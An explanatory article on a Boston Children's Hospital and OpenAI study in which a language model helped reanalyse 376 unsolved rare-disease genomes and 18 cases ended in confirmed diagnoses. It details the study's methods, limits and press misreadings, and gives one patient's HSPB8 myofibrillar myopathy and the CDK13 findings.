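# The 18 diagnoses in the Boston Children's Hospital and OpenAI rare disease study, and what they changed for the patients

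## The study, the 18 patients and what counted as a diagnosis

On June 18, 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and the AI company OpenAI reported 18 diagnoses in patients whose illnesses earlier genetic testing had failed to explain. The team ran stored data from each of 376 unsolved cases through o3 Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the scientific literature and writes a reasoned answer. Specialists checked the model's suggestions, clinical laboratories confirmed the ones that passed this check, and physicians made the diagnoses. Aaron Jaech and colleagues published the work as *LLM-Assisted Reanalysis of Unsolved Rare Disease Genomes Increases Diagnostic Yield* in NEJM AI, a journal from the group behind the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that runs ChatGPT.

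The cases fell into four groups. The largest was 200 children who had died suddenly without an evident cause, which doctors call sudden unexpected death in pediatrics (SUDP). Another 100 were children with neurodevelopmental conditions, which affect how the brain develops, and 61 were people with rare neuromuscular diseases, which affect the muscles or the nerves that drive them. The last 15 were children and adolescents with early psychosis. The hospital's Manton Center for Orphan Disease Research ("orphan" means rare) did the hospital's part of the work.

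### Rare genetic diseases and the limits of sequencing

In the United States, a disease counts as rare when fewer than 200,000 people have it. According to the Manton Center, 30 million Americans have a rare disease. Many of these diseases are genetic. A person's DNA, or genome, is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters, called bases. It contains about 20,000 genes, most of which are instructions for building a protein. Everyone inherits one copy of nearly every gene from each parent. Everyone's DNA differs from the standard reference sequence, and geneticists call each difference a variant. Most variants are harmless, but some cause genetic disease by damaging a gene the body needs.

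In a dominant disorder, damage to one copy of the gene is enough to cause the disorder. The variant responsible is often *de novo*, meaning that the child has it and neither parent does. In a recessive disorder, both copies have to be damaged, and typically each parent is healthy and carries one of the two variants. The damage can also be a deletion or a duplication, in which a longer stretch of DNA is missing or present twice.

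Doctors search for the variant by sequencing (reading out) the patient's DNA. Exome sequencing covers the parts that code for proteins, and genome sequencing covers nearly everything. Brownstein, Madden and colleagues (2026) report in *Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey* that exome sequencing gives a diagnosis to 25 to 58% of patients, and that genome sequencing adds as much as 8% in the remaining cases. OpenAI estimates in *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), its own summary of the study, that roughly half of people with rare diseases still have no clear genetic diagnosis after extensive testing and specialist review.

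Part of the gap is technical. Standard machines read DNA in short fragments, which software then fits together, and some kinds of damage are hard to recognise from fragments. Long-read machines read thousands of bases at a time. *Long-read genome sequencing and variant reanalysis increase diagnostic yield in neurodevelopmental disorders* (2024) reports that seven of 96 cases involved variants that could be properly interpreted only with long reads. These included an inversion (a stretch of DNA turned back to front), two repeat expansions (short sequences copied too many times) and the loss of a single base. All the variants had left traces in the older short-read data, but the software had missed them, got their size or structure wrong, or discarded them as poor quality.

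A laboratory can also read a variant correctly but report nothing because nobody has yet linked that gene to a disease. As researchers publish new findings, a later look at the same data can succeed where the first one failed. Reanalysis means examining stored sequencing data again, with newer knowledge or methods, after an earlier analysis found no answer.

Reanalysis led to diagnoses before anyone used a language model for it. The Manton Center describes a study of 744 families, most of whom had already had exome sequencing without getting a diagnosis. Genome sequencing led to a diagnosis in 29% of the families. Reanalysis of the old exome data would have been enough for 18%, and extra checks on that data would have added another 3%, so only 8% needed the new sequencing. In an earlier project, the Manton Center reprocessed the exomes of two patients with presumed recessive disorders and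 found, in each, the second variant that the original test had missed.

Looking for a diagnosis takes a lot of work. Catherine Brownstein, scientific director of the center's Gene Discovery Core and one of the study's authors, described her routine in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), a recorded panel discussion. She starts with the known disease genes, then looks at *de novo* variants, then at genes in which the child has inherited a variant from each parent, and then at deletions and duplications. For every interesting variant, she checks databases to see whether it is common, considers whether it would harm the protein, and reads about the gene. She may spend several hours on a variant before realising that it cannot be the answer and starting on the next. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports that she spent six years on a single family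 during her PhD. Alan Beggs, the Manton Center's director and also an author of the study, told the OpenAI panel that about 5,000 families had enrolled with the center and that perhaps 2,000 still lacked a diagnosis.

### One case, from the packet to the family

For each case the team assembled a packet of de-identified information. It included the patient's phenotype, meaning their observable features and symptoms, which the team coded with the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary that gives each feature its own number. Weakness, for example, has a different number from the foot drop that weak ankles cause. Every packet also included basic facts such as age and gender, and some included clinicians' notes or a descriptive diagnosis.

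The second ingredient was the variant table, and Beggs explained to the OpenAI panel how analysts make one. Sequencing a genome produces a file of perhaps 500,000 rows, one for each variant, with 20 to 30 columns of information. Analysts first remove the variants that are common in the general population, since these are unlikely to cause a rare disease. Several thousand remain, sometimes as many as 10,000, in perhaps 500 to 1,000 genes. The table listed each variant's rarity, its predicted effect on the protein, and its classification in ClinVar, a public database to which laboratories submit their judgements of variants. It also recorded how good the signal was in each family member.

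Most cases included sequencing data from the child and both biological parents, which geneticists call a trio. A trio narrows the search a great deal. An analyst needs the parents' data to tell whether a variant is new in the child, and whether two variants in the same gene came from different parents, as expected in a recessive disorder.

The model worked from a filtered table of variants rather than the full three billion bases, so it could not normally find a variant that an earlier step had failed to detect. OpenAI lists several kinds that the researchers did not systematically evaluate: structural variants (large rearrangements, deletions and duplications), repeat expansions, changes deep inside the non-coding parts of genes, and mosaicism, in which only some of the body's cells carry the variant. In one patient with early psychosis, the model did use a run of low-quality entries to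 infer a large deletion that was missing from its table.

The team then prompted the model for the most plausible molecular explanation and the reasoning behind it. Other software usually returns a ranking. For example, GeneDx Multiscore, which Brownstein and colleagues used in separate work, takes in HPO terms and clinical summaries and gives every gene a percentile score. Reviewers can use the score to decide where to look first, but they can't see from it why they should look there. Jaech and colleagues wanted an argument that a person could check, connecting the patient's features with the inheritance pattern, the evidence on the variant and the published literature. They call this approach "explanation-first".

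A typical report listed between two and half a dozen candidate variants, Beggs told the OpenAI panel, and sometimes none of them was right. Researchers told ABC News (*AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty*, 2026) that the process took about six to 10 minutes per case. At that pace, one pass through all 376 cases would take about 38 to 63 hours. That excludes the time experts spent on the reports. The researchers did not measure that time, or how much of it went into candidates that did not lead to a diagnosis.

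At least two team members reviewed each candidate and settled disagreements by consensus. They used the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and Association for Molecular Pathology (ACMG/AMP) rules, which clinical laboratories follow to classify variants as benign, likely benign, of uncertain significance, likely pathogenic or pathogenic. Evidence can include a variant's rarity, its predicted damage, its inheritance within the family and laboratory experiments.

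### The three conditions for a diagnosis

Jaech and colleagues defined a diagnosis before they began. The variant had to be pathogenic or likely pathogenic under the ACMG/AMP rules. A CLIA-certified laboratory, meaning a US laboratory certified under federal rules to issue clinical test results, had to confirm it. The clinical team also had to have given the family the result.

In classification, experts judge whether the variant can cause disease at all. Laboratory confirmation checks that the variant is real, because an apparent variant in research data may be a sequencing artefact. It cannot show that the variant explains the patient's illness, so the diagnosis depends heavily on the experts' comparison of the gene with the phenotype. Results also had to be returned to patients, so a promising entry in a research database did not count as a diagnosis.

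A pathogenic variant alone is not a diagnosis, as a case from a separate series of six families by Brownstein and colleagues shows. An earlier test of a four-year-old boy with a muscle disease had found a pathogenic variant in one copy of his *RYR1* gene. His father carries the same variant and is healthy, because this type of damage to *RYR1* generally causes disease only when it affects both copies. The test also found a variant of uncertain significance in another gene, *KLHL40*, which the boy had also inherited from his father. The researchers eventually solved the case with that variant and a second one in *KLHL40*, and the *RYR1* variant was irrelevant.

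The definition is strict, so the 18 do not include leads that are plausible but unconfirmed. The best known of these, a link between the gene *S1PR1* and the skin condition vitiligo, is still a hypothesis. Brownstein told the OpenAI panel that the team was still investigating many other such leads. A diagnosis also did not have to affect treatment to count, and the researchers did not measure whether the diagnoses changed anyone's care.

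### Tests on cases with known answers

The team first tested the workflow on patients with known diagnoses, before trying it on unsolved cases. OpenAI reports that the model gave the correct gene and variant in duplicate runs for 48 of 51 cases in a mixed set of rare conditions. It gave the correct diagnosis in duplicate runs for 45 of 57 cases in a neuromuscular set. In a set of 15 cases with long-read genomes, it named the correct gene every time and found both disease-causing gene copies for 12 of the 15.

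These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The team used the solved cases to improve its instructions to the model as well as to test it. Suyash Shringarpure, an OpenAI researcher and co-author, told the OpenAI panel that the model's early mistakes resembled those of human analysts, such as trusting a variant that the sequencing machine had read too few times to be sure of. The researchers added warnings about such errors to the prompt, and the share of correct answers rose to about 80 to 90%. Solved cases are also easier than unsolved ones, because somebody had already found the answer in this kind of data.

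Brownstein describes an early trial, smaller than the three above, in which the model got 19 of 20 solved cases right. Brownstein and Spichak both report that when the team looked into the twentieth, it found that the patient had a second genetic diagnosis, which the clinicians had missed and the model had caught. Geneticists call this a dual diagnosis, meaning that one patient has two separate disorders that each explain some of the symptoms.

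The model also rated its own confidence. The mean minimum score was 85.6 for solved cases that the model consistently got right and 42.1 for wrong or undecided ones. OpenAI cautions that these scores are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 85 does not mean an 85% chance of being right. The reviewers used the scores to decide which candidates to examine first.

### Results in the four groups

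The table shows the diagnostic yield, the share of examined cases that ended in a confirmed diagnosis. The confidence intervals come from the paper's abstract. A moderator of HIFA, an online forum on health information, posted the abstract in reply to Najeeb's *The Independent* (2026), a message about that newspaper's coverage. The last column lists what OpenAI named for each group in its summary.

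| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield | 95% confidence interval | Conditions or genes named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 4.9 to 17.6% | None identified as a diagnosis in this group |
| Neuromuscular | 61 | 4 | 6.6% | 1.8 to 16.0% | *HSPB8* (myofibrillar myopathy); *CDK13* |
| SUDP | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.1 to 3.6% | None |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% | 1.7 to 40.5% | 22q11.2 deletion (DiGeorge syndrome) |
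| Total | 376 | 18 | 4.8% | 2.9 to 7.5% | |

A confidence interval gives the range of true yields that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. For the early psychosis group, which had two diagnoses among 15 patients, the interval runs from 1.7% to 40.5%. If the true yield were 1.7%, a group of 15 would still produce two or more diagnoses about once in 40 tries. If it were 40.5%, the group would produce two or fewer about as rarely. The highest percentage in the table is therefore also the least certain, and these numbers do not show that early psychosis is easier to solve than neuromuscular disease. The clearest difference is between SUDP and the neurodevelopmental group, whose intervals do not overlap.

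The overall yield of 4.8% depends heavily on the mix of cases. More than half of the 376 were sudden deaths, which are less likely to have a single-gene cause. Without them, the yield is 16 of 176, or about 9%. Neither figure can be used to predict what another hospital would find, because its unsolved cases would be a different mix and might have had less scrutiny beforehand. Many of the cases in this study had already been through several commercial or institutional analyses and been discussed by teams of specialists from different fields.

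OpenAI's summary names genes or conditions for at most five cases, so it leaves at least 13 of the 18 diagnoses unnamed. It explicitly identifies only the *HSPB8* case as one of the 18. For *HSPB8* and *CDK13*, it raises the possibility of phenotype expansion, which means evidence that variants in a known disease gene cause a wider range of features than doctors had described. It also mentions two cases that each involved a pair of genes, without saying which group they came from. In one, variants in *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* together helped explain muscle and neurodevelopmental features. In the other, the explanation was digenic, meaning that variants in two genes, *TTN* and *SRPK3*, were both needed to cause the disease.

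The company also counts seven of the 18 as rediscoveries, diagnoses already established elsewhere but missing from the research record that the team reviewed.

### How much of this was the model's doing

The study had no comparison group. No geneticists reviewed the same 376 cases with current literature and plenty of time but without a language model, so it is impossible to say how many of the 18 diagnoses they would have found. According to OpenAI, similar reanalysis studies report single-digit percentage gains in heavily reviewed cases, so the study's 4.8% is within the usual range. An audience member at the OpenAI panel asked how much of the gain came from the model's reasoning and how much from giving it the right data. Shringarpure could not recall whether the team had tested other models, and said the data preparation had definitely been important. Jaech and colleagues call for prospective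 studies at several hospitals with comparator baselines. OpenAI now has newer general-purpose models and a specialised one for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind, but the study tested none of them.

The reviewers may also have trusted the model too much. Spichak interviewed Aranzazu Viñas, an assistant professor at the University of the Basque Country, whose research suggests that doctors keep trusting an AI's judgement even after new clinical information shows it is wrong. She expects errors to be harder to spot in rare disease, where evidence is thin and uncertainty is high. Her concern applies to this study because the reviewers could see the model's confidence scores while they judged its candidates, and a high score attached to a fluent explanation could bias them towards accepting a diagnosis.

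However, the published rules for classifying variants constrained the reviewers, and a clinical laboratory had to confirm every diagnosis. In several cases public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so that part of the judgement did not depend on the model's argument. The risk that reviewers deferred to the model seems greater in the unusual cases, where the patient only partly matched the gene's known disorder and the reviewers had to decide how much mismatch to accept.

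### Misreadings in the coverage, and the separate figure of 40

The most common error is leaving out the total of 376 cases. ABC News wrote that the researchers had taken the genetic data of 18 pediatric patients and run it through the model, which makes it sound as if every attempt succeeded. *The Independent* wrote in its headline that AI "gave" answers to 18 children with illnesses so rare that doctors were stumped. The moderator who replied to Najeeb objected that the article had never mentioned the 376 cases, and added that "18/376 is not so impressive as 18/18". The objection is fair, although 18 of 18 was never a realistic standard for cases that specialists had already failed to solve. The trade outlet TechInformed gave both numbers in the opening sentence of *Boston Children's uses AI to diagnose previously unsolved rare diseases*.

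Calling the 18 patients "children" is also misleading. Their illnesses or deaths brought them into pediatric research, but ABC News notes that many are now adults, and Kyra, the one it interviewed, is 28. Two of the 18 came from the SUDP group and had died before the study examined their cases, so their families received the results.

The model produced a list of hypotheses, and OpenAI states that it "did not diagnose any patient". OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) describes the model, o3 Deep Research, as a publicly available research version of ChatGPT. It was not built for diagnosing these patients, although ABC News called it newly developed. The team developed the workflow around it, which consisted of the packets, the prompt and the review. OpenAI does not present the study as a reason for patients or clinicians to use its products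 for diagnosis.

On May 29, 2026, three weeks before the paper came out, OpenAI published a customer story, *Boston Children's uses AI to unlock new diagnoses* (2026), that credited the hospital's use of AI with a larger number, more than 40 diagnoses of previously unresolved rare conditions. The story attributes these diagnoses to a system that the hospital calls a "co-pilot geneticist", and lists them beside 60,000 working hours saved and more than $7 million in redeployed labour. It does not state how many cases the hospital examined, what it counted as a diagnosis, or whether the 40 include any of the 18. The two figures may overlap, so they should not be added together, and only the 18 are reported with the number of cases needed to calculate a yield.

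## Kyra Benton and myofibrillar myopathy

Kyra Benton's story is the fullest public account of any of the 18 patients, and her diagnosis is one of the four in the neuromuscular group. According to OpenAI, her mother noticed the first sign in karate class when Benton was nine and could no longer get as low in her stances. She was also slowing down at soccer practice and stayed on her toes when she walked or ran. Her pediatrician could not explain the weakness and referred her to a specialist.

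NBC News' *AI helped diagnose 18 children whose rare diseases had stumped doctors* (2026) describes the next few years. The specialist, an expert on neuromuscular disease in New York City, did not know what was wrong. Benton's health kept getting worse, and doctors at Boston Children's Hospital had no answer either. She then developed severe heart problems. At 13 she had a tracheotomy, an operation that opens the windpipe through the neck, and by then she depended on a ventilator and used a wheelchair. Her condition has since plateaued.

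Benton told NBC News that she had come to terms with never knowing what she had. Then, in the summer of 2025, a genetic counsellor from the Manton Center called to say that the team had traced her illness to a frameshift variant in the gene *HSPB8*. She had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the muscle fibres.

Reports disagree about how old she was when the call came. NBC News quotes her as saying that it was about a week before her 20th birthday, and Newswav's *18 children had illnesses so rare doctors were stumped*, a reprint of *The Independent*'s story, repeats that age. OpenAI says it was her 28th birthday, which fits the other dates much better. ABC News put her age at 28 in June 2026, less than a year after the call. The caller told her that "about 15 years" had gone by, which would make her 12 or 13 at the start of that period if she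 was about to turn 28, around the time of the tracheotomy. If she was about to turn 20, she would have been four or five, before her symptoms started.

### How a faulty HSPB8 protein weakens muscle

A muscle fibre contains myofibrils, long threads that shorten when the muscle contracts. Each thread is made of many short segments joined end to end at Z-discs. Every contraction strains the Z-discs and damages some of their proteins. A damaged protein can lose its folded shape and stick to others, so the cell has to remove it before clumps form.

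The protein that *HSPB8* encodes is part of this clearing system. *The Spectrum of Small Heat Shock Protein B8 (HSPB8)-Associated Neuromuscular Disorders* (Rashed, Nath and Milone, 2025) describes the steps. Two HSPB8 molecules attach to a larger protein, BAG3, which holds the parts of the system together. HSPB8 and a partner protein, HSPA, then bind the damaged protein. HSPA can sometimes refold it. Otherwise, an enzyme tags it for disposal with a small protein called ubiquitin. Another protein, p62, binds the ubiquitin and connects the damaged protein to a membrane, which encloses it and delivers it to the part of the cell that breaks down waste.

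Cells read a gene three letters at a time, and each group of three specifies one amino acid in the protein. A frameshift variant adds or removes a number of letters that is not a multiple of three, so every later group is wrong. In many genes, the misreading soon produces a stop signal, and the protein is too short or the cell destroys the messenger RNA. Most of the *HSPB8* frameshifts that cause muscle disease make the protein too long. They lie near the end of the gene, so the cell reads past the normal stop signal and adds a long tail of extra amino acids before it reaches another one.

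The protein can gain either of two tails, depending on how the variant shifts the reading frame. Gaining one DNA letter, or losing two, adds about 20 amino acids. Losing one letter, or four, adds about 50, making the protein roughly 245 amino acids long instead of the normal 196. *Novel HSPB8 mutations in severe early-onset myopathy* (Tedesco, Peric and colleagues, 2025) reported three new variants that produce the longer tail. OpenAI does not give Benton's exact variant, so the tail her protein has is not publicly known.

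Tedesco and colleagues put one of the long-tailed variants into mouse cells that resemble motor neurons. Normal HSPB8 spread evenly through the cells, but the long-tailed version formed clumps. These clumps also trapped most of the clearing system, including normal HSPB8, BAG3, HSPA and p62, and proteins already tagged for disposal piled up. The experiment suggests that one bad copy of the gene is enough to cause disease because the faulty protein also traps the normal protein made from the other copy. However, the researchers made the cells produce unusually large amounts of the protein, and the cells were not muscle cells.

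A simpler explanation may be that a patient with one working copy of the gene makes too little HSPB8. *Dominantly inherited muscle disorders*, a 2024 review, describes patients with two of the short-tailed variants whose muscles contained 40 to 60% less HSPB8 than normal and no detectable lengthened protein. But mice that lack the gene entirely do not develop the muscle disease, which is hard to explain if a shortage is the whole cause. Tedesco and colleagues also point to a patient with a long-tailed variant whose muscle did contain clumps of the faulty protein. The evidence for toxic clumps in patients is therefore better for long-tailed variants than for short-tailed ones.

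Either way, damaged proteins accumulate, and the myofibrils break down, starting at the Z-discs. The fibres weaken and waste away, and fat replaces some of them. Variants in other genes can cause the same kind of damage. *Updates in Myofibrillar Myopathies (MFMs)* (Gurunathan, 2026), written for the Muscular Dystrophy Association, lists 13 numbered types, each with its own gene. The *HSPB8* form is type 13, or MFM13. Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man, a standard catalogue of genetic disorders, adopted that name only in early 2025, according to Rare Revolution Magazine's *Patient organisation Cure HSPB8 adopts new name*.

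### Benton's course beside the published cases

Very few people have been diagnosed with MFM13. ABC News, citing the patient organisation Cure MFM13, reported that only 60 cases of myofibrillar myopathy had ever been published. The article applied this figure to the whole family of diseases, but it almost certainly refers to type 13, which the organisation works on. In *Ending HSPB8 Myopathy*, a conference poster for the same organisation, Kordala and King count "a few dozen" patients and say they believe many more have the disease without knowing it.

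Most of the known patients fell ill much later than Benton. The NIH grant summary *Mechanistic and Translational Investigations of HSPB8-associated dominant rimmed vacuolar myopathy* describes a typical course in which weakness begins in the hands, feet or lower legs in a person's 30s or 40s, affects the muscles around the hips and shoulders in the 40s or 50s, and eventually makes a wheelchair necessary. The National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD) also gives early or middle adulthood as the age of onset. Rashed and colleagues give a wider range, from adolescence to mid-adulthood, with occasional cases in childhood. Their youngest patient first became weak at six.

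Breathing trouble is a recognised part of the disease, but it usually takes longer to become severe than it did for Benton. In one family that Rashed and colleagues describe, patients needed mechanical ventilation about 10 to 40 years after their first symptoms, while Benton needed it within about four. Heart disease seemed even rarer. A 2022 review, *Insights on Human Small Heat Shock Proteins and Their Alterations in Diseases*, found no link between *HSPB8* variants and cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle). In March 2025 Rashed and colleagues knew of one family with both.

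The three patients whose cases Tedesco and colleagues published that June are a closer match. The table compares them with Benton. In the table, lung capacity is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, compared with what doctors would expect for someone of that age and size.

| Patient | First signs | Walking | Breathing | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyra Benton | Age 9 | Wheelchair by 13 | Ventilator by 13 | Severe problems, type not reported |
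| Serbian man | Before age 20 | Needed a walker five years later | Lung capacity below 50% before his 30s | Severely thickened heart muscle; died in his 30s after his breathing and then his heart stopped |
| British woman, 30s | Before age 10 | About 100 metres at a time, with a stick | Lung capacity 50% | Thickened heart muscle from age 4; implanted defibrillator |
| American man, late 30s | Trouble running in early childhood | Still walking when examined in his 30s | Lung capacity fell from 69% to 47%; doctors recommended a breathing mask | Normal |

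Benton's early onset and heart problems fit this group better than the usual adult form, but nobody else in the group lost the ability to walk or breathe unaided so young. Her early signs fit *HSPB8* disease only loosely. The disease often starts in the muscles that lift the foot and tends to spare the calf, and a child whose calf muscles are much stronger than the opposing ones may walk on her toes. Difficulty with low karate stances suggests weak thighs or hips, where the disease starts in fewer patients.

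Tedesco and colleagues considered whether the heart disease had another cause. The British woman had been diagnosed at three with Kawasaki syndrome, an inflammation of the blood vessels that can injure the heart. But the syndrome rarely causes cardiomyopathy, and when it does, the heart muscle tends to stretch, while hers had thickened. The team also searched the patients' exomes for variants in genes that can cause inherited cardiomyopathy and found nothing relevant. The American man had no heart disease, but his uncle, who also had a muscle disease, died of cardiomyopathy in his 50s. The uncle's DNA was not available, so the team could not check whether he carried the family's variant.

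The long tail may make the disease start early and affect the heart. All three patients had it, as did a child with early-onset disease in another group's report. But these are only a few people, and Tedesco and colleagues do not know whether cells respond differently to the two tails. Severity can also vary within a family, as the American man's mother has the same variant as her son but a milder illness.

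### Phenotype expansion

OpenAI describes Benton's diagnosis as a possible phenotype expansion, because the damaging *HSPB8* variant "did not perfectly match" the gene's best-known disorder. Doctors usually first describe a genetic disease from a few families with similar symptoms, because researchers tend to group families that way. When laboratories later sequence people with a wider range of symptoms, they sometimes find damage to the same gene in patients with quite different symptoms. If they find enough of these patients, doctors have to revise their description of the disease.

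The list of diseases linked to *HSPB8* has grown more than once. In 2004 researchers linked the gene to a disorder of the motor nerves in a Czech and a Belgian family. Affected members first had trouble lifting their big toes, in their teens or 20s. Soon afterwards researchers found a variant in the same gene in a large Chinese family with a related nerve disorder, a form of Charcot-Marie-Tooth disease. Most of these nerve disorders come from variants that change a single amino acid, often at position 141 of the protein. In 2016 a report on two families added muscle disease to the list. In 2020 *Neuromuscular Diseases Due to Chaperone Mutations*, a review, still described nerve disease as the typical result of *HSPB8* variants and muscle disease as less common.

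OpenAI does not specify which disorder Benton failed to match. If it means the nerve disorders, the mismatch is real but not new, because several families with *HSPB8* muscle disease had already been reported. If it means MFM13 as doctors usually describe it, the surprising part is how young she was and how quickly she needed a ventilator. Tedesco and colleagues had published a severe early-onset form a year before the NEJM AI paper, so Benton's case would extend the known range of the disease, which was already widening.

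The word "possible" matters because a poor match can also mean that something else is wrong. Brownstein warned OpenAI's panel that analysts may find one variant, assume it explains everything and call the leftover symptoms an expansion when the patient has a second disorder. The reasoning can also become circular, because the more symptoms doctors accept as part of a gene's disease, the easier it becomes to blame that gene for almost any illness.

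Evidence that does not depend on the symptoms helps guard against this. Two of the three variants that Tedesco and colleagues reported were *de novo*, and none appeared in a comparison group of more than 120,000 exomes. For Benton, the public evidence is that her variant is a frameshift, the type already linked to *HSPB8* muscle disease, and that it met the study's requirements for classification and laboratory confirmation. This strongly suggests that *HSPB8* causes her muscle disease. The evidence that it also caused her heart problems depends more on her resemblance to other patients.

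### Whether new research made the variant interpretable

Benton may have got her answer because researchers had recently worked out what *HSPB8* frameshifts do. If her last contact with the researchers was about 15 years before the call, it was around 2010, when doctors knew *HSPB8* only as a gene for nerve disease. An analyst who saw the variant then would have had little reason to connect it with muscle disease. Brownstein told the panel that some of the 18 answers were variants in genes whose link to the patient's features was unknown when the case first came in.

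But she did not name *HSPB8* as an example, and OpenAI does not report when Benton's DNA was sequenced or which papers the model cited in her case. If it was sequenced after 2016, the most important publication was already available, and the variant was missed for some other reason.

The 2016 report probably mattered more than the 2025 papers. Once researchers had linked an *HSPB8* frameshift to muscle disease, a frameshift in that gene was a reasonable candidate in a patient with unexplained muscle weakness, even if she was unusually young. The 2025 papers would mainly have helped reviewers accept that the diagnosis fit her age and heart problems. The paper by Tedesco and colleagues may have come too late to help, because it appeared on June 4, 2025, and Benton got her call that summer, after expert review and laboratory confirmation.

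### What the diagnosis gave her

"I just didn't expect to get an answer in my lifetime," Benton told ABC News, and she thought her family hadn't either. She described the result as clarity and closure, and said it was at least nice to have a name for her condition. The diagnosis also put her in touch with other people who have it. Cure MFM13 runs a patient registry that helps researchers find people with this rare disease, and publishes a newsletter and a podcast for patients.

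No public account describes a change in Benton's medical care after her diagnosis. Myofibrillar myopathy has no cure, and the usual care is physical therapy, mobility aids, and monitoring and support for the heart and lungs. Rashed and colleagues recommend regular breathing checks and heart screening for patients with *HSPB8* muscle disease. These could catch a problem before it becomes an emergency in someone diagnosed early, but Benton had already been on a ventilator for well over a decade when she was diagnosed.

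Her future is also hard to predict from the diagnosis. OpenAI notes that doctors know little about the long-term course of her form of the disease. In published descriptions, the disease keeps getting worse, but hers has levelled off. Of the patients most like her, one died in his 30s and another was still walking at about the same age.

Benton was surprised to learn that AI had played a part. She told NBC News that she is not much in favour of it, but accepts that it has advantages and that breakthroughs like this one can change people's lives for the better. She told ABC News that it is a useful tool for researchers working on complicated cases, and added that "we do have to be very cautious". She said patients want to feel that people listen to them and that "you're not just a condition", and she wants a human being involved in life-changing health matters.

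### Treatments in development

As of late 2026, research on treatments for MFM13 is still limited to cells and mice. Gurunathan reported in June that no approved therapy acts on the underlying cause of any myofibrillar myopathy. In August, Shmara, Weiss and colleagues (2026) published the newest work on the *HSPB8* form, *Characterization of the frameshift c.515dupC knock-in mouse model of HSPB8-associated myopathy*. They bred mice with a frameshift variant found in several human families and gave them trehalose, a natural sugar, in their drinking water. Trehalose raises the amount of HSPB8 and stimulates the disposal of damaged proteins. The treated mice moved better, and their muscles had less abnormal protein build-up.

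The result is encouraging, but the mice were a poor model for a patient like Benton. They became weak only at 15 months, which is late in a mouse's life, and their muscle disease was mild. Their variant also adds a letter, so it belongs to the group with the short tail. A treatment that helps them might do less against a severe disease that starts in childhood.

Other researchers have looked for existing drugs that raise HSPB8 levels. Rashed and colleagues list colchicine, a gout medicine, among those that worked in cells. A phase II trial protocol has since included it, but for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a different disease in which damaged proteins also accumulate. Whether more HSPB8 would help someone with MFM13 depends partly on how the disease arises, which is unsettled. It should help if the problem is a shortage, but if the faulty protein traps the normal one, some of the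 extra HSPB8 could end up in the clumps.

The alternative is to stop cells from making the faulty protein. One method is RNA interference, in which a small RNA molecule blocks the message that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. Researchers tried it against *HSPB8* in mice with the nerve form of the disease and saw no improvement, though Rashed and colleagues suggest that a higher dose and earlier treatment might work better. *AAV-Delivered RNAi Targeting Mutant LDB3 Prevents and Reverses Myofibrillar Myopathy* (2026) reports success in mice with MFM4, a different type caused by variants in the gene *LDB3*. The treatment used a virus to deliver a molecule designed to block the message from only the faulty copy of the gene. A similar treatment for MFM13 would need a new molecule matched to the patient's *HSPB8* variant.

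## The other neuromuscular diagnoses, and cases with two genes involved

Three other patients in the neuromuscular group received diagnoses, but no public account clearly identifies their conditions. The most likely match for one of them is a patient with a damaging variant in the gene *CDK13*. OpenAI mentions this variant alongside Kyra Benton's as another possible phenotype expansion in the neuromuscular group, but does not say whether this case was one of the 18.

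It is also unclear whether the 18 include either of the two cases involving two genes, *LAMA2* with *FOXP1* and *TTN* with *SRPK3*. In both, the model proposed two genes although the prompt had asked for a single-gene cause. OpenAI describes these cases with the results for unsolved cases and calls the *TTN* and *SRPK3* explanation "previously unrecognized", so they probably did not come from the solved cases used for testing. But OpenAI does not rule that out, and it does not say which group either patient was in. If the *CDK13* case and both two-gene cases were neuromuscular diagnoses, they would account for the missing three. However, the patient with the *LAMA2* and *FOXP1* variants also had neurodevelopmental features and could just as well have been in the neurodevelopmental group.

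Some of the 61 neuromuscular cases may have come from a study of muscle diseases that Alan Beggs has led since 1991, though no source confirms this. Boston Children's Hospital reports that the study has enrolled more than 1,500 patients and their families. Almost 60% of the patients have a diagnosis, and another 11% have a candidate gene still under investigation. The study's published list of genes of interest includes *HSPB8*, *LAMA2* and *TTN*, but not *CDK13*, *FOXP1* or *SRPK3*, so an analyst who checked only that list would miss one gene in each pair.

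### A *CDK13* variant in a neuromuscular patient

*CDK13* encodes an enzyme that helps control how actively cells copy other genes into RNA. Damage to one copy usually causes CDK13-related disorder. Nearly all patients have delayed development or intellectual disability, and the other main features are heart defects present from birth and distinctive facial features. Many patients also have feeding difficulties, low muscle tone, or problems with speech and behaviour. *A Prenatal Presentation of CDK13-Related Disorder with a Novel Pathogenic Variant* reports more than 180 known patients worldwide, all with *de novo* variants.

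Muscle disease is not on that list, so the finding was surprising. Low muscle tone means the muscles are slack at rest, and in a child with a developmental disorder the cause is usually in the brain, not the muscle fibres. But a baby with a muscle disease can be just as floppy, so doctors may refer a child with CDK13-related disorder to a neuromuscular clinic. The patient in the study may therefore have had low muscle tone, a familiar feature of the disorder, but too few of the other features for doctors to recognise it. OpenAI does not report the patient's age, symptoms or exact variant, so readers cannot tell how unusual the case was.

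The description of this disorder has changed before, because researchers studied different groups of patients. Sifrim and colleagues described the first group in 2016, according to *CDK13-Related Disorder* (Contrò, Sherr and colleagues, 2025). They had sequenced people with congenital heart defects, so all seven of their patients had one. Later researchers also found *CDK13* variants in children with developmental delay, many of whom had normal hearts. In an early tally of published cases, 17 of the 37 patients whose hearts had been checked had heart defects. A neuromuscular clinic could likewise find patients whom heart and developmental clinics would miss.

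Researchers have also linked *CDK13* to recessive disease. *Wolfram-like syndrome with bicuspid aortic valve due to a homozygous missense variant* describes a Pakistani family in which three members had the same variant in both copies of the gene. They had severe hearing loss, diabetes and an aortic valve with two flaps instead of three. These features are very different from those of the usual *CDK13* disorder.

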